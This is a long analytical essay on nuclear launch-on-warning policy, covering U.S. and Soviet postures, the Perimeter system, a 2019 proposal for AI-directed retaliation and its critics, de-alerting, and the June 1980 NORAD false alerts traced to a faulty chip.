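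In 1968 planners at Strategic Air Command (SAC) studied a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the missile fields to stop the Minuteman force from launching. They concluded that "fire on warning" was the best military answer but "politically unacceptable". They thought the political objections might fade as warning systems improved and the procedures for reaching a presidential decision became faster.

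Several officials came to favour a position between SAC's and McNamara's, in which the United States would have the capability without committing itself to use it. Harold Brown, who later became defence secretary, wrote in 1970 that being able to launch on unambiguous warning would make an attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive". Perez agreed, though he said he wasn't advocating adoption. He suggested firing 200 to 300 missiles in response, at military targets away from cities, in the hope of limiting escalation. In 1975 Carl Builder and colleagues at RAND recommended developing the capability as a deterrent without announcing a policy. They did not think the survival of the silo missiles important enough to require a launch under attack.

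The United States therefore deliberately left the Soviet Union unsure. When the National Security Council discussed the subject in December 1975, Fred Iklé, head of the arms control agency, called the posture "accident prone". But Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials preferred to keep Moscow uncertain, and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, saw no disadvantage in appearing irrational.

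The Carter administration then added the option to the war plan despite its own analysts' doubts. A 1978 Defense Department study found that a credible capability to launch under attack could create "great uncertainty" for Soviet leaders but was no substitute for modernising the missile force. The study accepted that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, but advised against a policy that would force him to. The department later supported launch under attack as an interim measure to strengthen deterrence. From 1 October 1979, the plan included an option that used only Minuteman missiles.

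William Odom, a military officer on the White House staff, wrote a memo urging his superior to have the option cancelled. He thought the warning system wasn't good enough to show that the silos were under attack. He also found that the option aimed at "empty Soviet silos" and some conventional military targets, nearly the opposite of what Garwin had advised. And if the president ordered a larger strike a few minutes later, the first explosions could destroy the later warheads. The memo probably went no further than his superior.

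Carter's 1980 directive on nuclear strategy, PD-59, kept launch on warning out of declared policy but required pre-planned options for it. Reagan's directive NSDD-13, the source of the phrase "irrevocable manner," kept the ambiguity and added that bombers must be ready to take off on warning. During the 1980s, planners extended launch under attack beyond the Minuteman force to bombers and submarine missiles. Von Hippel notes that the "interim" posture for the silo missiles is still in effect.

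Keeping an opponent guessing deters only if the capability is real, but a real capability needs crews, codes and a timetable that would work just as well after a false alarm.

### Losing command in the first minutes

Another argument for prompt launch is that even if every missile survived an attack, the means of ordering their use might not. The Federation of American Scientists devoted *Command and Control* (1980), in the FAS Public Interest Report, to this problem. The victim of a first strike has to organise a reply with whatever telephone lines, satellites and officers remain, whereas the attacker had all of its own in place when it struck.

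The United States had few command centres. One weapon on Washington could kill the president and all 16 civilian successors and destroy the Pentagon. SAC kept a command aircraft permanently airborne, but one explosion about 300 miles above Chicago would send an electromagnetic pulse, a surge that damages electronics, across the whole country. In April 1979 the head of SAC wrote to Brown that the forces could carry out the new strategy's options only by firing at the first sign of attack or by attacking first.

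According to the National Security Archive, a Pentagon study from mid-1981 examined a submarine attack on command centres while American forces were fully alert. It allowed 3.5 minutes between the first missile leaving the water and the strikes on those centres. No combination of systems and procedures could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in that time, and the chance of assured execution was "extremely low". The study supports the fear that an attack could prevent a launch, but it also shows that hurrying would probably have failed in the case where leaders had most reason to hurry.

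The scientists' federation drew a different lesson than SAC's commander did. It recommended making command systems sturdy enough not to tempt an attacker and avoiding threats to Soviet ones. It also expected that a government losing its communications would use the last working channel to send a final order to fire. But Desmond Ball, a strategist writing in the same issue, argued that command networks cannot outlast the forces they serve, because radars and antennas are hard to harden or hide and a head of government cannot be duplicated.

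### Perimeter

Soviet leaders had the same fear, with some reason. The federation reported that leaks about PD-59 had emphasised American attacks on Soviet command posts and leadership bunkers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter to make retaliation possible after such an attack.

The fullest popular account is David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), which relies heavily on former Soviet officers, among them Valery Yarynich, a specialist in nuclear communications. In outline, the system works like this:

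1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on and gives advance permission for a launch. At other times it lies dormant.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes of light, shocks in the ground and radiation.
3. The system checks whether the links to the leadership and the General Staff still work.
4. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, the decision passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
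5. If they decide to fire, they launch command rockets, which fly over the country transmitting the launch order to the surviving missiles.

People therefore act at the start and again near the end. Hoffman reports that the designers considered a version with no human step but that the Soviet Union did not adopt it. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, cite his description of a system that became "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had given the order. That description fits the last step better than the whole system. They also cite Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, who said that Perimeter was still working and had been improved. The United States had its own command rockets. The federation's report describes Minuteman missiles that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and would broadcast a last message for about half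 an hour.

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a false launch less likely because a leader facing an ambiguous warning could switch the system on and wait, rather than choose between firing at once and perhaps never firing. If the alarm was false, no explosions would follow and nothing would be launched, while others could still retaliate if the attack was real and killed him. Switching the system on is reversible, like starting a bomber's engines, so it needs much less evidence than a launch.

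This means a leader who waits can be confident of some reply, but he still has a reason to hurry because waiting would lose many of the missiles in silos. The two automatic conditions are also less independent than they look, since a single accidental explosion at a command centre could both set off the sensors and cut the links. If that happened while the system was on, only the officers in the bunker could prevent a launch. A secret system can also reassure its owner without deterring other countries, because they don't know it exists.

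### Proposals for an automatic American system

Lowther and McGiffin, two American specialists in deterrence, proposed in 2019 that the United States might need an automated system of its own. They argued that new weapons were shortening the time for a decision. They cited a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, and pointed to stealthy cruise missiles that could destroy parts of the command network before anyone responded.

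Under their proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. An artificial intelligence system would detect an attack, choose one of the approved responses and direct forces to carry it out. They stressed that this went well beyond Perimeter, because the machine would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

They presented it as one of four options. The others were forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles moved by road and rail; a policy of striking first when intelligence indicates an imminent attack; and placing American weapons close enough to opponents to give them equally short warning and push them into negotiating. They said that each had drawbacks and that their main concern was not which one the country chose. They conceded that artificial intelligence was "no panacea", and that a machine cannot learn nuclear war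 over repeated rounds, as it can the game of Go, which is a difficulty for any learned system in command and control.

The replies came quickly. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) described the idea as giving artificial intelligence control over the launch button. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), published in the magazine that ran the original article, answered that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue".

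RAND analysts objected in 1979 that launch under attack would "give the Soviets control over when our ICBM force was used", as Schaefer quotes them, and the same objection can also be made against the proposal. The more fully a government fixes its replies in advance, the more control it gives to an opponent who learns the rules or can imitate the signals. The threats that Lowther and McGiffin chose present a second difficulty. Faster decisions might help against a hypersonic missile that the sensors can see, but they don't help against a stealthy cruise missile that escapes detection, because the machine receives no warning to act on.

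Their comparison with Perimeter also leaves out the difference that matters most for false launch. Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions, while a machine built to beat a six-minute deadline would have to act before any occurred.

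## The case that false launch is the greater danger

A false launch starts a nuclear war where there was none. The country under the missiles then faces a real attack and has every reason to fire back, so the state that launched by mistake brings on itself the strike it feared. A failure to launch is also a disaster, but by that stage much of the harm has already happened. Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp, two MIT researchers writing in War on the Rocks, point out that launching before impact does nothing to reduce the number of warheads that explode on American soil. (It might, if the reply destroyed missiles that the attacker was keeping for a second strike.)

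False launch is also harder to correct. A president can't call missiles back after launching them, but one who waits can still launch ten minutes or ten hours later, provided someone can give the order and someone can receive it. Von Hippel notes in his Arms Control Association article that Minuteman missiles on test flights carry explosive charges that can split the booster open if it veers off course. Armed missiles carry none, because an enemy who learned the destruct code could use it to destroy a real retaliation. Von Hippel thinks engineers could make that risk "infinitesimal".

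To answer the argument that a state known to wait invites attack, opponents of prompt launch must also show that enough weapons would survive to make an attack pointless, and that somebody would survive to order their use. The evidence for the first claim is much better than for the second.

### York's "preprogrammed President"

Herbert York, a physicist and former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, objected to launch on warning in Scientific American's *Military Technology and National Security* in 1969. He accepted that it was technically workable, but Schaefer quotes him as calling it "morally and politically unacceptable" to make a launch decision on such short notice, with only a "preprogrammed President" taking part.

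York (1970) argued in *Herbert York's statement to Subcommittee on Arms Control, under Senate Foreign Relations* that the time for a decision would run from a few minutes to perhaps 20, which is too short to consider what the signals mean or check whether they are false. The decision would therefore fall to a computer, a preprogrammed president or the president's preprogrammed delegate. Each would carry out a plan written long before by "apolitical analysts in an antiseptic and unreal atmosphere". York's objection therefore applies even if the electronics work perfectly and a human gives the order.

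He also described a conflict between a "hair trigger", which lets a system respond in time, and a "stiff trigger", which stops it firing by accident. He had already applied this to missile defence in *York Testifies on ABM* (York, 1969). An interceptor may stand idle for years and must then fire at exactly the right second, yet it must never fire on a false alarm. York called these requirements contradictory and said they must lower the system's reliability. But offensive missiles need not face the same problem, he said, because retaliation doesn't have to happen at a moment the attacker chooses. Launch on warning gives up this advantage by making a retaliatory missile as dependent on timing as an interceptor.

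York then asked the senators to consider the Soviet position. The Soviet Union kept a larger share of its deterrent in fixed silos than the United States did, so more accurate American missiles would push it towards launch on warning. American safety would then depend on how well Soviet computers recognised false alarms, which Americans could not ensure. Garwin hoped that both sides would have the capability to launch on warning, but York wanted them to build forces that didn't need it.

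### Critics inside the government

In 1975, Fred Iklé called launch on warning "accident prone". According to the National Security Archive, Henry Kissinger replied that command arrangements could ensure that no missile was launched without presidential authority. Those arrangements would not stop a president who believed a false alarm from ordering a launch. Iklé, who later served in the Reagan administration, continued his criticism in a June 1980 *Washington Post* article on the growing risk of accidental war.

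Paul Nitze, another hawk who deeply feared Soviet missiles, also objected. He said in 1970 that launching on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in "a time of intense crisis", though he conceded that vulnerable silos might force the United States into it anyway. That same year, a Pentagon review panel doubted whether any president could be sure that an attack was in progress, or that retaliation was justified, without confirmation of nuclear explosions.

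In *Launch From Under Attack* (Odom, 1979), a memorandum to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, William Odom called the new option "most unwise". He doubted the sensors, but found it "more troubling" that an enemy would very probably attack the warning system and disable it. If so, the option would carry a risk of false launch every day and might still be unavailable in a real attack.

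Five days earlier, duty officers had woken Odom at four in the morning because a radar was reporting, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land off Oregon (Odom, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, 1979). The report was false. He told Brzezinski that the call was "chilling" and had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes that remained (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022). His verdict on the sensors may have been too harsh, though. Within weeks, the National Security Archive notes, other parts of the warning network helped to show that a much larger alarm was false.

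Bruce Blair, a critic who had served on a launch crew, said he practised launching on warning a hundred times between 1972 and 1974. He argued that when procedures are built for speed, crews are punished for doubt. His main example, which von Hippel quotes, was the two most frightening false alarms, in which the warning crews took eight minutes to cancel the alert instead of the three that the protocol allowed, and lost their jobs for it.

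General George Lee Butler, the first head of Strategic Command, described similar pressure on the president. The war plan required destroying 80% of the adversary's nuclear forces, and planners found that they could not guarantee this if the president rode out an attack. They responded, he said, with a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch". If Butler is right, the briefing would push a president toward prompt launch, even though the official statement is that the United States does not rely on it.

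### What waiting would cost

Montoya and Kemp estimated how many silo-based missiles would survive if the president waited. They simulated four Russian attacks on the 400 American missiles. The first three aimed one, two and three warheads at each silo. The last used every ballistic missile Russia has deployed, which was enough for three warheads on 214 silos and four on the other 186. They ran each attack 10,000 times, using published figures for missile accuracy and silo hardness. They also assumed that every Russian weapon worked and that no explosion disturbed the warheads arriving after it. Both assumptions exaggerate the damage.

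The one-warhead attack left 205 ± 9 missiles and the largest attack left 102 ± 9 (95% confidence intervals). The United States would also keep about 1,000 warheads on submarine missiles and hundreds of weapons for its bombers. In the largest attack, Russia would use 1,386 warheads to destroy 298 missiles that carry one warhead each.

The intervals presumably show how much the result varies between runs if the assumed accuracy and hardness are right, so they understate the real uncertainty. The lower figure looks especially sensitive to those assumptions. In the one-warhead attack, a warhead destroys its silo about 49% of the time. If every additional warhead did as well, independently of the others, the largest attack would leave about 42 missiles, not 102. The additional warheads in the model must be much less effective, probably because Russia would have to use less accurate missiles. If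 those missiles became more accurate, the number of survivors could fall well below 100.

Montoya and Kemp also asked whether 102 missiles would be enough. By their count, Russia's nuclear forces present 138 targets: 126 silos, seven bases for mobile missiles, three bomber bases and two submarine bases. Two warheads for each silo and four for each base would take 300 of the 400 American missiles, leaving 100 for leadership, industry and other military targets. After an all-out Russian attack there would be no point in hitting empty silos and launchers, so the United States would have 102 missiles for the targets that originally had 100. (This also writes off the bomber bases, although the simulated attack used no bombers. Putting them back adds 12 warheads to the requirement, which changes little.)

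The comparison is less favorable for a smaller attack. If Russia fired 400 warheads and kept nearly 1,000, the United States would have 205 silo missiles left. Setting aside 100 for the other targets would leave 105 for the forces Russia had held back, which may not be enough. The submarines could cover any shortfall, but the argument would then depend on them after all.

### If the attack kills the president

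Montoya and Kemp argue that the United States will respond to a genuine attack whether or not it can launch promptly. They conclude that launch under attack makes the use of nuclear weapons more likely only when the alarm is false.

This goes too far, because it assumes that a president or successor survives the first explosions and can reach the forces. Prompt launch would also make a difference in a real attack that gave the president time to order a reply before killing him or cutting his communications. A submarine attack on Washington hardly fits this description, since it might leave no time for prompt launch either. An attack that began with land-based missiles fits better, because they take half an hour to arrive, but an attacker who wanted to paralyse the command system would have good reason to use submarines first.

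This exception matters more when a larger share of alarms is real, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that waiting would prevent any reply in a fifth of real attacks. In the earlier example, where 1% of alarms are real, prompt launch could then prevent a failure to launch in at most one alarm in 500. It would cause more false launches than that unless the president rejected all but about one in 500 of the false alarms. In the crisis example, where 91% of alarms are real, prompt launch could prevent a failure to launch in up to 18% of alarms and could cause a false launch in at most 9%.

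The case against prompt launch is very strong in calm periods, but in a crisis it depends on how accurately leaders judge the chance of attack. If fear leads them to overestimate that chance, the 91% figure is wrong, and so is the comparison. The two errors also differ in the harm they do. A late or missing reply saves no one at home, but its main harm comes earlier, if the attacker expected it and attacked for that reason.

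Launching faster is also only one way to protect against losing the president. Blair told the National Security Archive that Cold War instructions let top commanders act without the president, but only after they had confirmation of an attack. In arguing against prompt launch, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* quotes a 2015 State Department statement that the command system and the submarines at sea "would survive a surprise attack". Strategic Command seems less confident. According to von Hippel, its worries about command are why each silo missile can be launched from any of five underground bunkers or from an aircraft.

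### Riding out and deciding under attack

Riding out an attack protects best against a false launch because leaders wait for nuclear explosions, which a faulty circuit can't produce, though they could still mistake an accidental explosion for an attack. Riding out also means losing the silo missiles, and it raises the risk of a failure to launch because the attack could destroy the command system. Von Hippel would keep bombers ready to take off on warning during a crisis, because they can turn back. Today they couldn't take off in time in a surprise attack, because the United States took its bombers off alert in 1991 and the Union of Concerned Scientists estimates they need up to 24 hours to get airborne.

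Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, proposed an option between launching at once and doing nothing. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who commanded NORAD, had watched many exercises and thought a president would very likely be uncertain in the vital minutes. Under his "decide under attack" option, an uncertain president could order a reply that would begin a few hours later. Submarines, bombers already in the air and any surviving silo missiles would carry it out. If no warheads landed, the president would cancel the order. If the attack was real and killed the president, the forces would go ahead. A president who survived could change the reply in light of what had happened.

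This could reduce both errors, because it gives leaders hours to find out whether the attack is real without giving up the ability to retaliate if they die. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) adds that an attacker would gain less by using hacking to confuse the president, because doubt would no longer stop retaliation.

The difficulty with a delayed launch order is that the forces fire if they hear nothing further, whereas nothing is launched if a president rides out an attack without giving an order. Winnefeld thought this could go wrong only if a false warning and a presidential launch order coincided with either the loss of the whole command network in peacetime or an incapacitated president with no successor at hand. He called the odds of this minuscule.

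That estimate would be fair if the events were independent, but a single opponent could cause more than one of them. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that someone might feed a convincing false attack into several systems, wait for the order and then disrupt communications. They expect the delay and the surviving channels to give enough protection, because a false attack destroys no transmitters. Requiring evidence of a nuclear explosion before the order took effect, as Perimeter does, would remove much of the remaining risk.

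Winnefeld would also keep the silo missiles, both as a backup and because they are the quickest to fire. He would keep the option of launching at once, so the president could still launch on a false warning. Falcone and colleagues would instead replace launch under attack with the delayed option.

### Taking missiles off alert

De-alerting means making missiles physically unable to launch at short notice, so a president who believes a false alarm cannot fire them at once. Crews could remove the warheads and store them elsewhere, or put a barrier over each silo. Other countries could check either measure fairly easily, and both would take a long time to undo.

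A quicker method uses a safety switch already in every Minuteman silo to protect maintenance workers. The switch opens a circuit so that a launch command can't ignite the missile's first stage, but the crew in the control centre can still monitor the missile. When George H. W. Bush took 450 older Minuteman missiles off alert in 1991, maintenance crews needed no more than two days to set the switches. Blair estimated that crews could do the same for a force of 450 in about half a day, and undo it just as fast.

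The Union of Concerned Scientists says that using this switch would "eliminate the risk" of mistaken launch. That is true of the silo missiles while they stay switched off, but not of the whole arsenal, because submarines could still fire within about 15 minutes of an order. Their crews are under less pressure to do so, since an attacker can't find the submarines.

De-alerting also has a drawback that Montoya and Kemp leave out of their figures. They treat the 102 to 205 surviving missiles as usable after an attack. If the missiles were switched off, someone would presumably have to visit each silo before its missile could launch, in a region just contaminated by hundreds of nuclear explosions. For the first hours or days, any retaliation would have to come from submarines and any bombers that had escaped.

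The American government's main objection to de-alerting is that it could lead to a "re-alerting race", in which each side hurries during a crisis to get its missiles ready before the other. This would look like preparation for war, and the side that finished first might see a brief chance to strike. The Union of Concerned Scientists answers that such a race can happen only if a state thinks it needs its missiles on alert. It therefore proposes also removing prompt-launch options from the war plans, so that there would be no reason to re-alert the missiles in a crisis.

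This reply is logically sound, but it depends on leaders sticking to the policy when they are most afraid. A switch that crews can reverse in half a day makes the policy easy to abandon. Slower methods make a sudden reversal harder, but they also leave a longer gap between when the first side finishes and when the second does. Submarines limit the danger on both sides because the slower side could still retaliate. But Russia relies more heavily on its silos than the United States does, so it would have more reason to hurry.

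Montoya and Kemp say that the United States could reinstate launch under attack if its submarines became vulnerable and Russian forces became able to threaten enough of its silo missiles. Reinstating it years before a confrontation would be fairly safe, but doing so during one would send the signal that critics of de-alerting worry about.

### The defenders' answer and the present postures

American governments have defended the prompt-launch option in much the same words for decades. The nuclear policy reviews of 2002 and 2022, both quoted by Montoya and Kemp, deny that the missiles are on "hair trigger" alert and point to rigorous safeguards, though those safeguards still have to work within the few minutes that prompt launch allows. The 2002 review described safeguards against "accidental and unauthorized launch", and the 2022 review added "misinformed" launch, the error that critics such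 as York and Blair had in mind.

Some defenders think critics exaggerate the record. According to an article on the defence site Warrior Maven, Hart and Goldwater's 1980 report shows that the false alerts came nowhere near starting a war. That is a fair description of 1980, but handling four serious alerts correctly doesn't show that the system would handle hundreds more correctly. The article also says that Blair withdrew a claim that he could have launched missiles on his own when he was a crew officer. That claim concerned unauthorised launch, so withdrawing it doesn't affect his argument about presidents and false alarms.

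Several presidents have disliked the posture but left it in place. George W. Bush said as a candidate that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create "unacceptable risks", and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack. Von Hippel reported that in September 2024 launch under attack still applied to the Minuteman III missiles, and that the Pentagon planned to keep it for their successor, the Sentinel. The 2022 review said that the United States did not rely on it to ensure a credible response. Von Hippel thought this statement would help a president resist pressure to launch only if that president knew the subject well.

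In 2024 the Senate Armed Services Committee also pressed for a plan to add warheads to the silo missiles more quickly. The Obama administration had cut each missile from three warheads to one so that an attacker would have to use more warheads than it destroyed. Putting warheads back would make each silo a better target and increase the pressure to launch its missile before it is destroyed.

Russia's posture is harder to establish. At arms talks in 1970, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said that new warning systems would let governments launch their silo-based missiles before an enemy strike landed. This is hard to reconcile with Khromov's testimony that the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning, though Semenov may have wanted the Americans to believe that it would. The National Security Archive reads Vladimir Putin's remarks of October 2018 as strongly suggesting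 that Russia would launch on warning, and Blair thought that this had become central to Russian planning. Russia's published policy on nuclear use is consistent with that reading.

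## Whether electronic error can be made as small as one likes

How dangerous it is to launch on warning depends partly on how often the warning is wrong. One argument for relying on machines is that engineers can make purely electronic error as small as they like, while nobody can put a limit on the errors that people and machines make together. If so, a government with only minutes to decide might do better to leave the decision to the electronics. Whether people add or remove errors is a separate question. The claim about electronics is partly true, and the best example concerns the launch order.

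In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, Borning (1987) quotes a calculation from Richard Garwin's case for launch under attack. Garwin supposed that a missile would fire only on receiving a secret 20-digit code. Lightning or electrical noise might produce a stray signal resembling an attempt at the code, probably less than once a year. Even with 1,000 stray signals a minute, he wrote, chance firings would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. At that rate, about 526 million signals would arrive in a year, and since there are 10²⁰ possible codes, the chance that one of them matches is about 5 in a trillion. Each extra digit makes that chance ten times smaller, so this one kind of error can be made as small as one likes.

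Borning, a computer scientist, accepted the calculation "in a narrow sense" but called it "most misleading" because it ignores everything else that could go wrong. A longer code does not, for instance, stop a president from sending the correct code after a false alarm. Preventing that requires the warning to be as reliable as the code.

### Voting among channels

Adding equipment can make warnings more reliable too. Suppose a channel, meaning a sensor with its computers and links, gives a false signal for 1 in 1,000 harmless events and misses 1 in 100 attacks. If channels err independently, the results of combining them are approximately:

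| Rule for reporting an attack | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Both of two channels | 1 in a million | 2 in 100 |
| Either of two channels | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any two of three channels | 3 in a million | 3 in 10,000 |
| Any three of five channels | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |

If the system requires both of two channels to report an attack, a false alarm occurs only when both err at once, so the probabilities multiply to 1 in a million. But the system now misses an attack if either channel misses it, which doubles the rate of misses. Accepting a report from either channel has the opposite effect. With two channels, choosing between these rules is much like moving the threshold.

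Adding a third channel makes both errors rarer. Under the two-of-three rule, a false alarm requires at least two channels to err together. There are three possible pairs, each with a 1 in a million chance of doing so, which gives about 3 in a million. The same reasoning gives about 3 in 10,000 for misses. Compared with one channel, false alarms are over 300 times rarer and misses over 30 times rarer. Going from three channels to five reduces both errors by about the same factors again, and on these assumptions adding more channels can make them as small as one likes.

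The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study for Congress, described sensors that a future launch-under-attack system might use, including satellites, radars, aircraft, rockets that would carry infrared sensors into space, and detectors for nuclear explosions. The study recommended combining sensors that used different physical principles. It put the cost of better sensors and communications at several billion dollars, which was cheap compared with hiding or moving the missiles, but concluded that both false launches and failures to launch would always be possible.

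### Failures that strike every channel

The figures in the table hold only if the channels err independently. A common-cause failure is a single fault that defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Suppose that 1% of each channel's errors come from a cause that affects every channel. The two-of-three rule then gives about 13 false alarms per million harmless events instead of 3. Five channels still give about 10 per million, and adding more can't lower the rate further, because 10 per million is 1% of the original 1 in 1,000. Misses likewise can't fall below 1 in 10,000. Past this point, the system can be improved only by removing shared causes.

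A small shared cause of error also greatly weakens the evidence from two sensors that agree. The arithmetic in favour of dual phenomenology starts with the earlier sensor, which had 99% detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, and whose alarm had only about a 1% chance of being real. If a second, independent sensor of the same quality agrees, the odds rise by another factor of 9,900, and the chance that the attack is real becomes about 99%.

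Now suppose that 1% of the false alarms have a shared cause that triggers both sensors. Both will then report a false attack in about 1 in a million harmless events, instead of 1 in 100 million, and the chance that a joint alarm is real drops from 99% to about 49%. Adding a third sensor exposed to the same cause would leave that chance at about 49%.

The 1% figure is invented, and the real share could be much smaller. But it would have to be about 0.1% before a joint alarm was 90% likely to be real, and nobody could confirm a share that small by watching the system. At the earlier example's rate of one false alarm every six years, collecting 3,000 false alarms would take 18,000 years, so engineers have to infer the share from the design.

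Using sensors that rely on different physics matters more than using many sensors, because they share fewer causes of error. According to Borning, Garwin's plan would have relied on several infrared satellites without waiting for radar. Extra satellites protect against one satellite breaking down, but they protect less well against something on Earth that looks like a missile plume in infrared, because more than one of them may see it.

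Sensors that use different physics still send their data through shared systems. *An Example in Which System Integrity is Critical*, a chapter that traces cause and effect through the American launch process, treats a coordinated corruption of satellite and radar data as very unlikely. It assumes, plausibly, that after more than half a century people have studied and blocked the ways in which both kinds of sensor could fail together. The chapter identifies a weaker point in the systems that carry the combined data to the person deciding, where a fault could show a false attack or hide a real one.

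Borning expected this weak point to grow. He quotes a defence industry manager who wanted "fully automated methods" of merging data because there was too much for people to merge by hand. As more data is merged automatically, more depends on one program, and people have less time to check its output.

A single cause that disables several systems is often mundane. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975, a fire in one cable tray disabled many redundant safety systems. Borning took this as a reason to be sceptical of any calculation that gets a tiny probability of failure by assuming that systems fail independently.

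A crisis can also act as a shared cause. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders in Europe were told of unidentified jets over Turkey. There were also reports of 100 Soviet-made fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. The jets were swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. The crisis had put everyone on the lookout for a Soviet move, so the four reports were probably not independent. A program that treated them as independent would have multiplied their likelihood ratios and found strong evidence of such a move.

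An opponent can also deliberately make failures coincide. The Office of Technology Assessment's answer was to make the sensors so hard to disrupt that a Soviet attack on all of them would by itself virtually justify retaliation. This might deter tampering, but it creates another way for a false launch to happen, because an accident that disabled every sensor at once could look like such an attack. Schaefer cites the science writer Nigel Calder, who had a similar worry about the mere appearance of interference with reconnaissance or communications.

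### The false alerts of June 1980

The best-documented electronic false alarms came from a part of the system that handled data after the sensors had collected it. At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers telephoned NORAD, where the staff had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still sent the bomber crews (about 100 for B-52s, by Borning's account) to their aircraft to start the engines.

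The display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Soon the display showed missiles again, this time land-based ones. Later, a display at the Pentagon showed submarine-launched missiles.

The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference and then a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater explain that he called the second one to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But it also set off routine protective measures. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to leave, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was happening. According to Borning, the alert was cancelled 3 minutes 12 seconds after it began.

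The command posts had three reasons to disbelieve the displays:

- The sensors had detected nothing.
- The numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack.
- Different command posts were seeing different numbers.

Officers could check the sensors because the satellites and the main coastal radar for submarine missiles sent data directly to all four command posts, as well as through NORAD. The northern radars, which would confirm an attack by land-based missiles, reported only to NORAD. The other two reasons to doubt the warning were partly luck, because they depended on the fault producing random errors. If a fault had put the same believable number on every screen, the officers' only reason for doubt would have been that the sensors had detected nothing.

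NORAD kept its equipment in the same configuration, hoping that the error would recur and engineers could trace its source. It recurred on 6 June at 3:38 p.m., and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer. The method worked, but engineers were looking for a fault on a system still connected to the bomber force. In September 1980, NORAD opened a separate test facility where they could try out changes without that risk.

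The investigators traced the error to a single 74175, a common integrated circuit, in a communications multiplexer. The multiplexer put the results of NORAD's analysis into messages and sent them to the other command posts. It also sent the constant test messages, in which the faulty chip changed zeros to 2s. The 2s appeared in random places and went to random command posts. Four analyses ruled out tarnish on the chip's pins as the cause of the failure.

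Besides changing the test message, NORAD installed a display of its outgoing messages, which its staff had never been able to see. It also added a program to check that each message matched the data that went into it, and an alarm that sounded whenever a real attack message went out. Technicians inspected more than 400 circuits with over 3,000 wires and corrected wiring errors.

Four events led to a threat assessment conference in the 18 months to June 1980, and a broken component caused only one of them, the alert of 3 June. In October 1979, a radar picked up a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and reported a launch and impact. The November 1979 event came from simulated attack data in the live system. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles in a training exercise, and the projection of where one of them might land was unusual. Perfect chips would have prevented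 only one of the four events, though four is a very small sample.

Borning was also concerned that Soviet sensors might have detected American bombers starting their engines. Soviet commanders might then have raised their own readiness, giving American sensors a real change to detect. Pentagon officials said they saw no rise in Soviet readiness that day, but at a later press conference they could not guarantee that another false alert would not start such a chain of reactions. Better electronics on either side would not stop the chain once it had begun, because each side's sensors would be working correctly.

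### What error-checking codes catch

The messages that went wrong in June 1980 carried none of the standard protections against transmission errors. The simplest is a parity bit, an extra bit that the sender adds to a message's ones and zeros so that the total number of ones is even. If a fault flips a single bit, the total becomes odd and the receiver can detect the error. In ordinary binary, the digits 0 and 2 differ by one bit, so a parity bit for each digit could have exposed every false 2.

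If two bits flip, the total is even again and the parity check misses the error. A cyclic redundancy check catches far more errors. The sender treats the message as one long binary number, divides it by an agreed divisor using arithmetic without carries, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and compares the remainders. About 1 in 65,000 randomly scrambled messages would pass with a 16-bit remainder, and about 1 in 4 billion with a 32-bit remainder. NORAD added both kinds of check after the alerts.

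As with Garwin's code, extra digits make this error as rare as anyone wants. But the sender has to calculate the check before the message reaches the faulty part. If the multiplexer had calculated it after the chip inserted the 2s, the check would have matched the false message. A check also can't detect data that were false to begin with, so the simulated attack of November 1979 could have passed.

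Checking messages for errors slightly increases the risk of a miss, because the receiver discards damaged messages, and during a real attack one of them might be a genuine warning. The sender can repeat the message, which takes time, or use an error-correcting code, which includes enough extra information for the receiver to repair limited damage. The small added risk seems worth accepting for the false alarms these checks prevent.

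The American warning system lacked such ordinary protection in 1980. Hart and Goldwater found that the military bought warning computers under the same procedures as payroll computers, though they did not trace the alerts to those procedures. A typical upgrade took five to seven years, and NORAD's main system, conceived in 1968, had entered service only in 1979. NORAD's installed equipment therefore lagged behind what engineers could achieve in principle.

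### Shared software and missing moons

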